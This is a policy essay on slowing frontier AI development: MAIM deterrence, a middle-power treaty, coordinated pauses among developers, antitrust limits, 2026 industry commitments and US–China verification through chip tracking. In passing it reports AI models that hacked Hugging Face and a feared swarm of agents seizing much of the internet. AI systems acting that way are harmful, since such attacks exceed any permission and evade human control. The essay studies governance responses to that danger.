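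Nuclear deterrence is a threat against a state that uses a weapon, while MAIM is a threat against a state that is building one. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but the two sides may judge differently how close an AI project is to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make the standoff more stable. Rivals would tell each other in advance how they might respond to particular provocations, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Forethought mentions a more extreme version of this idea, putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

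Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. To protect secrets, an AI might examine the code and report only whether the site complied. Rivals could also set up a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states a reason to accept inspections, so that AI can later advance without provoking an attack.

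They doubt a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that others had stopped. The middle-power treaty partly addresses this objection by adding inspections and penalties, though the strength of the penalties depends on which states join.

### Giving many states an off-switch

MAIM mainly gives power to states that can already disable a superpower's data centres. One proposed variant would spread that power more widely. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few guarded sites, supervise AI research there and give members access to the results for approved uses.

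If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A minority of about 30% of members could use a collective off-switch. States with the means could still act alone in an extreme case, including against the body if someone had captured it.

The low threshold would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project. It would also let a minority demand favours. In a body with 40 members, 12 could threaten to shut down everyone's AI unless they received a larger share of the computing power. A 60% threshold would make blackmail harder, but it would let 17 members block a shutdown.

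The variant is also meant to reduce the competition that MAIM would leave in place. Two countries with equally good AI could still race to automate their factories and armies, and each might remove human supervision to go faster. Sharing technology and computing power through one body would weaken that pressure. But that body would be enormously powerful, so its safety would depend on whether members could switch it off.

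The proposed model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority. France announced the plan in May 1950, and the institutions were working by summer 1952. But no founding member had to give up a lead it thought might soon make it dominant. The author suggests that France, Britain and the EU take the initiative, but is unsure whether the strategy would do more good than harm.

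### Could anyone see a breach in time?

All three schemes require outsiders to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Large data centres are easy to find, but a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Even very large programmes can stay secret. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, and Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only from defectors.

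IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would foresee a decisive American advance in AI. It suggests that even a rapid acceleration of AI research would probably be slow enough for China to notice in its early stages. But even if Chinese spies described an American project accurately, their government might fail to predict what it would lead to. Very fast progress may also catch China by surprise, while very slow progress may never give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave China with less to deter.

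Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automated researchers speed up AI development tenfold. If a rival took three months to detect such a project, confirm its purpose and decide what to do, the project would make as much progress in that time as previously took two and a half years.

False alarms are a danger too. Suppose that 2 out of 100 large data centres are breaking the rules, and that a detection method catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about seven sites, about five of them innocent. That may be good enough for choosing where to send inspectors, but it is far too inaccurate to justify sabotage.

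### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state should carry out its threat only if doing nothing would be worse. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in domination or catastrophe, and that disabling the project would halve that chance. If it considers those outcomes as bad as a great-power war, it should act only when the risk of starting one is below 10%. If it put that project's chance of ending in domination or catastrophe at 2%, the limit would be 1%.

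The threat therefore depends on what each side believes about AI and what it thinks the other believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is an ordinary product will not expect anyone to risk a war over it.

Governments also have to decide how precisely to describe what would provoke them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to know in advance which responses to expect, and the middle-power treaty proposal has the same aim. A precise limit can tempt a developer to stop just short of it, and progress in algorithms may soon make it obsolete. The multi-state variant favors deliberately vague limits, because a government that names an exact limit may feel forced to act when somebody crosses it. But a vague limit is easier to cross by mistake.

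Most middle powers could not credibly threaten force against a superpower. According to the variant, France and Britain could, because they have nuclear weapons and a limited attack on an isolated data centre might not lead to nuclear war. One piece of evidence is that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war. A French attack on an American data centre would be an attack on an ally, and few people in Washington would believe a threat to launch it.

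Economic threats are more believable, especially those that would cost coalition members little, such as refusing export licences for new chip-making equipment. Members might be most reluctant to stop importing American AI services, since they would immediately lose access to the best models.

### Could the threats themselves cause a war?

Deterrence does the least harm when nobody has to carry out the threat. If it fails, the harm may accumulate because sabotage only delays a project. If each act of sabotage gained six months and carried a 3% risk of war, gaining five years would take ten acts, with a combined risk of about 26%.

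Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the milder options could disappear. Frontier projects will probably have much better security in future, and may use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. If sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government might then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

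Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025), reply that the tension comes from superintelligence itself, since states would have reasons to attack a rival's project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They conclude that it is better to prepare for this than to improvise in a crisis. This is a good argument for private warnings, hotlines and remote data centres, but a weaker one for public threats, which could push a government to attack when it would otherwise have waited.

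A weak coalition could also encourage its members to look for other ways to protect themselves. In the debate over the middle-power treaty, one commenter expected some states to find weapons of mass destruction cheaper than building their own AI industry and easier than coordinating with other states. Such weapons might protect a country's independence for a time, but every new arsenal would make an AI crisis more dangerous.

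### Would the members bear retaliation?

The United States would probably not retaliate against every member equally. It could threaten one with tariffs and offer another better access to chips. Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the United States has increasingly used its economic and security leverage to extract concessions from partners.

Members could resist this by compensating whichever state was singled out. In the trade model mentioned earlier, Canada would lose about a tenth of its economic activity, or roughly $230 billion a year, in a complete break with the United States. A coalition of India and the rich democracies could cover that loss with about 0.6% of its combined output. Compensation would stop working if the United States cut off all the members at once, because nobody would be left to pay.

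Money also can't replace military protection. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces, and either might leave the coalition if Washington made leaving a condition of protection. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. The US would benefit if middle powers believed him, but he is right that they have different enemies and protectors.

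One of the treaty's drafters has accepted that the first version did not deal properly with this kind of pressure. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, and said that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence has little to gain from a trade concession. But a less convinced government may refuse to join a treaty that punishes leaving so heavily.

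### When a leader thinks it is about to win

Sanctions harm the target every year, while winning the race might make up for all of that harm at once. Suppose a superpower values its chance of winning at 10 units, and sanctions do it 3 units of harm a year. It should give in if it expects to need more than about three years and four months to finish. Even if complete isolation raised the harm to 8 units a year, the superpower would carry on if it expected to finish within 15 months.

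Pressure that seems strong today could therefore fail later, even if the coalition keeps all its members. This makes the treaty hard to time, because governments may join only when the danger looks close, and by then a leader may be willing to endure almost any pressure.

The authors reply that they included self-defence for this reason, and that they would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough to avoid using any of its penalties. They also expect severe economic measures to slow the superpowers' AI programmes, giving middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

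Sanctions that reduce a leader's ability to build AI don't depend on changing its mind. But stopping exports of chip-making machines would do little to slow a project that already had its chips. To stop a project a year from success, the coalition would probably need measures that carried a serious risk of war. The treaty's economic measures are therefore useful mainly if they start several years earlier.

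### Is deterrence better than racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as a possible but temporary alternative to racing. Better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites would eventually leave rivals with no huge data centre to threaten.

A standoff could make AI safer or more dangerous. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, but it would also encourage states to build AI that seeks power over their enemies, and such AI might be harder to control. The two authors point out that states would want AI to favour their own side anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would worsen this problem.

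They can't say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause nuclear escalation, and they leave open whether states should pursue MAIM. They are more confident about cooperation, including inspections and penalties that both sides accept, because it can reduce the fear of domination without the same danger of war. Deterrence could gain time for negotiations, but open hostility could also make them impossible.

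Given this assessment, a state could seek the time that deterrence might provide without making threats of its own. It could support inspections and hotlines between rivals, which would be useful with or without threats. A threat to attack is much harder to justify, because it immediately increases the risk of war and its benefit depends on uncertain beliefs about both AI and the rival.

### What one state can do while the coalition is small

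Gabriel Alfour, another of the treaty's authors, thinks that a single G20 country could once have led the campaign against superintelligence. Alfour now finds it almost inconceivable that one would. A state that agrees with the treaty's aims should therefore avoid imposing its penalties alone, since it would bear the cost without affecting the race. It can still do several useful things:

- It can sign conditionally and pass a law that brings the trade restrictions into force when the coalition reaches both thresholds. This shows other governments that it is serious while costing it little.
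- It can train inspectors and pay for research on verification, which any later agreement would need, including one between the United States and China.
- It can concentrate on the members that would make the most difference. For a group of rich democracies, persuading India would achieve more than signing up ten small European neighbours.
- It can line up other suppliers before it confronts anyone, while keeping its access to frontier models.

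A small first group can still matter if it controls a chokepoint. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have about 2% of world output and less than 0.5% of the world's population, but ASML gives them disproportionate influence over chips, as long as its foreign suppliers cooperate.

Diplomacy may also produce results before a treaty does. *A World Rearmed* (Caballero-Anthony, 2026), a commentary on arms control, proposes that middle powers pursue quiet diplomacy and new norms instead of grand treaties. The Netherlands and South Korea have already led worldwide consultations on military AI, which produced declarations in favour of human control. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes these efforts as mostly disjointed and reactive. They show that smaller states can bring others together, but declarations do not stop developers from training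 models.

The state should decide in advance what would count as failure. The clearest signs would be these:

- After two years, no country with more than 200 million people has joined or begun serious negotiations.
- Governments sign but pass no laws, train no inspectors and put no money into a compensation fund.
- Members accept bilateral deals that forbid them to take part in rival AI arrangements.
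- The main chip suppliers stay out, so the coalition grows without gaining leverage over AI.
- The coalition is growing too slowly to reach its thresholds while sanctions could still work. If the rich democracies had all signed and membership then grew by two percentage points of world population a year, they would need more than five years to reach 20%.

If several of these signs appear, the state should put most of its effort into an agreement that needs fewer members. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree to track the advanced chips and equipment they export without waiting for 1.65 billion people to join.

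## Agreements among developers

Several frontier developers have said they might slow down if their rivals did the same. An agreement among a handful of companies would need far fewer signatures than a treaty. The companies that joined would lose little ground to one another, but they would lose ground to developers outside the agreement. However, the best open-weight model is about three months behind, so the leaders could probably stop together for several weeks and still be ahead.

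### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, its rivals stop too:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and stops work on similar models.
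3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop developing and releasing similar models.
4. The developer that found the problem contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models they had already released. They can't restrict access to open-weight models, so no developer in the scheme could openly release a frontier model.

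Alaga and Schuett leave open when a model "fails" and which other models are "similar". One failure could stop every frontier developer if any model trained with comparable computing power counts as similar, but it might stop no one else if only models with the same design count.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop:

| Version | What developers do | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
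|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Publish test results and respond to public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Sign a contract to test, warn one another and pause | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each sign with the same auditor, whose findings can stop them all | The auditor | The auditor |
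| Legal requirement | Test and pause because the law obliges them to | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they see a mutual auditor as close to the best balance between effectiveness and feasibility. The auditor would give every company the same tests, and no company could declare its own model safe. But a mistaken pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, so companies might not trust one organisation with the decision to pause.

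A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a lagging one might do so to catch up. Open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make such deception riskier. A pause could also end with a sudden jump in capability if researchers kept improving their methods on small models and then applied all the improvements at once.

The paper is less convincing about China. It argues that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, that export controls would hold them back, and that they had less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason no longer holds.

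### What antitrust law allows

A joint pause might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering justifications. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause closely resembles a limit on output, because rival companies would be agreeing to hold back new models.

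He finds that the risk depends on the version:

- Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because companies that each decide for themselves have made no agreement.
- A pausing agreement carries the most risk. A court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se.
- A mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.
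- A legal requirement largely removes the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

The promises, warnings, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also a legal danger, because they all help to prove that an agreement exists.

A safety justification might not save the agreement even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

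The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They could reduce the risk by publishing guidance on when a safety pause falls under the rule of reason, but that guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general. A law requiring developers to stop at stated thresholds would protect them better, though Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass one.

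Companies can also lower the risk themselves. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make separate commitments without discussing them, send warnings through an auditor and share no commercially sensitive information. They also suggest not retaliating against developers that stay out, although this removes one way of pressuring a careless rival. European law raises similar problems, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition.

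### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relays a count from that evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. Based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, these were about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, respectively. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

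The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. It set no trigger for a future one, committed no company to anything and didn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He compared it to engineers promoting a bridge because it could improve commutes, when experts disagreed about how likely the bridge was to collapse.

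Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it was not simply a protest by employees against their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. By September he also wanted models to improve more slowly, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

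He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, without waiting for new laws.

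Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse but do little about self-improvement, since a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, did not accept that the whole industry had to slow down.

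Governments were less receptive to the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance.

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and presented a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. This is much looser than a promise of employee-like access. Meta could sign the accord without accepting a slowdown, and Trump praised the companies for their "self-policing".

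### What the companies have done since October

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that helped develop the idea of its scaling policy. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

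METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Rivals and governments need this kind of information to judge how fast the race is moving.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but wrote that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling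 the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The weaker accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from that promise.

Anthropic may not have fully kept its promise either. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have valuable secrets to protect.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five rules he wants for companies at or near the frontier:

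- They would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or approved third party would test and audit them, and officials could block models that posed unacceptable risks.
- They would all admit embedded evaluators.
- They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
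- They would meet safety standards that rise with capability, and officials could stop the training or use of a model that fell short.

The last rule resembles Alaga and Schuett's legal requirement, but it would stop only a developer whose own model fell short.

Anthropic also immediately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. Even if runaway self-improvement took six generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, the waits would add only 84 days.

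The actual delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If research goes *N* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the work by *w* × (1 − 1/*N*) days, provided the work isn't finished before the wait ends.

| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
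| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore slows progress little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. That is a sensible design for a speed limit, but a 14-day wait is too short to matter much in any of these cases. A longer wait would also give people more time to study the new model before it helps build its successor.

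### Which steps change a rival's calculation

A promise to slow down should affect a rival's plans only if companies that intend to keep racing are less likely to make it than companies that intend to slow down. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to slow down or to race. As in the example based on Carlsmith's essay, the developer should slow down only if the chance that its rival will slow down is above 57%. If every company that meant to slow down would sign a letter promising to do so, but so would nine out of ten that meant to race, a signature would raise that chance only from 50% to 53%, which is still below the threshold.

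Suppose that eight out of ten companies that meant to slow down would admit an inspector who could publish freely, compared with four out of ten that meant to race. If a company admitted one, the probability that it meant to slow down would rise to 67%, which is enough to change the developer's choice.

Four questions help to separate the two kinds of step:

1. *Cost.* What does the signer give up, even if nobody follows?
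2. *Outside checking.* Can somebody the signer doesn't control see whether it is keeping its word?
3. *Trigger.* Which event obliges the signer to act?
4. *Consequence.* What happens if it breaks its word?

| Step in 2026 | Cost | Outside checking | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Almost none | None | None | None, since it promises nothing |
| Amodei's call for companies and governments to coordinate | Some political criticism | None | None | None |
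| Altman's promise of employee-like access | High if kept in full | Outsiders can compare it with the later agreements | None | Embarrassment |
| White House accord | Low | An evaluator that the company chooses | None | None in law |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Staff time, secrecy and the risk of bad publicity | Strong | None for slowing down | METR can publish what it finds |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Similar, but with less access | Partial | None known for slowing down | Mainly damage to its reputation |
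| Anthropic's delayed training | At least six weeks on one model | Weak | None, since Anthropic decides when it is ready | Possible legal liability for misleading investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A few days per model | Weak, unless METR checks it | A new model that advances the frontier | Damage to its reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | High for every developer it covers | Officials and approved auditors | Stated capability levels | Officials can stop training or release |

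METR's access to Anthropic is the strongest step anyone has carried out. It makes cheating easier to detect but does not oblige anyone to slow down. The proposed law does best on all four questions, but it has not been enacted. Even a statement that is easy to make can be useful if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each mainly needs reassurance that the others will cooperate. The July letter showed the staff of each company that many people at the others shared their concern.

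The evaluator METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could become a mutual auditor if each company publicly committed to pause similar work whenever METR reported a specified dangerous capability at either one. To keep the antitrust risk low, each would have to make this decision separately, because a court might infer an agreement if they had planned the commitments together. METR would also need enough access to OpenAI to notice such a capability.

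### Does coordination mainly protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. If every developer stops for 60 days, a company that was 30 days ahead is still 30 days ahead afterwards and has had two months to sell the best product.

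Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is just as suspicious of the steps announced in November. In October, Anthropic had told investors that it was delaying its next training run and listed the delay as a business risk. A month later, 11 days after its shares began trading, Amodei presented the same delay as caution. Meanwhile, the company had released its new products on schedule. The article also argues that nobody outside the company can check the delay or the 14-day wait. That is probably overstated, because METR's researchers now work inside Anthropic and false statements to investors can be illegal.

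One reply is that Amodei held his position before it became profitable. In June, saanyaojha wrote in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei had made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is a good defence of his support for testing and regulation, but a weaker one of his call to slow down, which he made only in September. In the same essay, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

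Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Outsiders can't easily confirm how much of the lead it lost.

A rule can be good for everyone even if it benefits its author, and its design determines how much it protects the leader. A joint halt preserves the leader's position, while a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would delay the leader and let others catch up. With research 1.25 times as fast, a 60-day wait would cut a 30-day lead to 18 days. Amodei's proposed law would also cover close rivals, so it would narrow the gaps between the leaders less than their lead over everyone else.

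Amodei agrees with Karpf that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. If officials set the thresholds and decide when work can resume, the leading developer has less opportunity to time a pause for its own benefit. The 14-day wait will also provide some evidence of Anthropic's motives. Waiting puts the company at little disadvantage while it is level with OpenAI or ahead, so keeping or lengthening the wait after falling behind would be a better sign that its concern is genuine.

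## Agreements between the leading states

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. Only the American and Chinese governments together can restrain nearly all of today's frontier developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, another actor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

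### Three designs

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The paper is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and is unrelated to Greenblatt's Plans A to E. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. As readers describe it, most of the remaining progress comes from additional computing power, while the two governments hold back improvements in algorithms.

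Plan A would also make all AI research public. This would make cheating easier to spot, let outsiders judge whether a system is safe, and discourage companies from paying for advances that rivals could copy immediately.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. An Executive Council, at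 first just the United States and China, would run the agreement.

The third design starts at home. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out how Washington could slow its own companies and then try to extend the rules abroad:

1. *A temporary pause.* Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.
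2. *Fixed shares of computing power.* At least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, because regulators can't easily tell it from work on capabilities. A company that cheated would pay for the research itself and give the results to its rivals.
3. *Older models for research.* Companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much longer version of the waiting period that Amodei proposed.
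4. *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum.

The government would start with the pause, then choose between fixed shares and older models. The risk limit would come last because competent assessors would need time to prepare. The limit rewards a company for choosing a safer method, even an expensive one. But it depends on judgement, so a government could use it against a company it disliked, whereas fixed shares treat every company alike.

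The group gives a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month as an example of a limit. If three companies each ran at that limit and their risks were independent, the total risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high. It assumes, for illustration, that racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk and that the United States could reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

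| | Plan A | Draft agreement | Domestic pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States and China first | A US–Chinese coalition that aims to include every country | The United States, then others if possible |
| What it limits | The pace of progress, especially in algorithms | Large training runs and dangerous research | Computing power for research, the models used in it, or assessed risk |
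| Who or what checks | Monitored chips and public research | Chip tracking, inspectors and interviews with researchers | Auditors inside the companies |
| How long it lasts | About ten years in the scenario | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | About a year, unless China slows down too |
| How it ends | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Governments lift the limits once safety methods have a long record of success | It becomes an international agreement, or the United States speeds up again |

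The year estimated for domestic pacing is longer than the present gap between the two countries, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. The group argues that Chinese developers rely on copying American models and algorithms, so they would slow down if the Americans stopped. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is safer for planning, because nobody has tested how fast Chinese laboratories would progress without American work to copy. Slowing down could even preserve the American lead if companies used the time to improve their security, since China might otherwise steal the most capable models soon after they were built.

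The designs also differ on when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that the United States should slow down sharply once companies would rather lay off all their software engineers than stop using AI. Its members give median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start now. Scher and colleagues would start as soon as governments are willing, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

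Commenters on the Plan A announcement disagreed about how long a delay would be useful. One wanted more than 25 years, so that people could first find ways to enhance human intelligence. The reply was that most people would be unlikely to have such enhancements even in 60 years. A long delay is easier to defend if governments can say what they expect to be different by the end.

### How verification would work

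*Verification* is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. For AI it relies mostly on hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that very few factories can make. Scher and colleagues would have governments do the following:

1. *Find the existing chips.* They would combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.
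2. *Count new chips where they are made.* Inspectors would record each chip and follow it to its buyer. This is feasible because the supply chain has so few suppliers at its main chokepoints.
3. *Move the chips to monitored sites.* Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. *Check what the chips are doing.* At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question, so traffic between chips is a useful clue. Devices built into the chips could later replace some inspections.
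5. *Examine the permitted training.* Developers could use only approved methods. An unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.
6. *Talk to the researchers.* Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations.

The limit of 16 chips would make a run of the size that the agreement bans very slow. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the threshold for monitoring in a week, but would take about two years to reach the size of run that is banned. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach that size in 12 days.

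The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. Suppose there were 10 million chips in the world and governments found 97% of them. The other 300,000 would be enough for several frontier training runs. If the world's stock later grew to 50 million and inspectors tracked every new chip, the same 300,000 would be only 0.6% of the total but could still train the same models.

Verification between states is harder than verification within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for domestic rules. But a state can tamper with hardware or interfere with its supply chain, so an international agreement needs more secure verification devices. These are not ready. The group wants governments to develop ways to refit data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Without this preparation, each country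 might have to switch off most of its AI chips while inspectors set up their checks.

### What inspectors could miss

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't detect better algorithms that let the same chips do more. At the low estimate given earlier, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that 16 hidden chips would need two years to train at the start could be trained on them in 80 days two years later. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by about a factor of seven.

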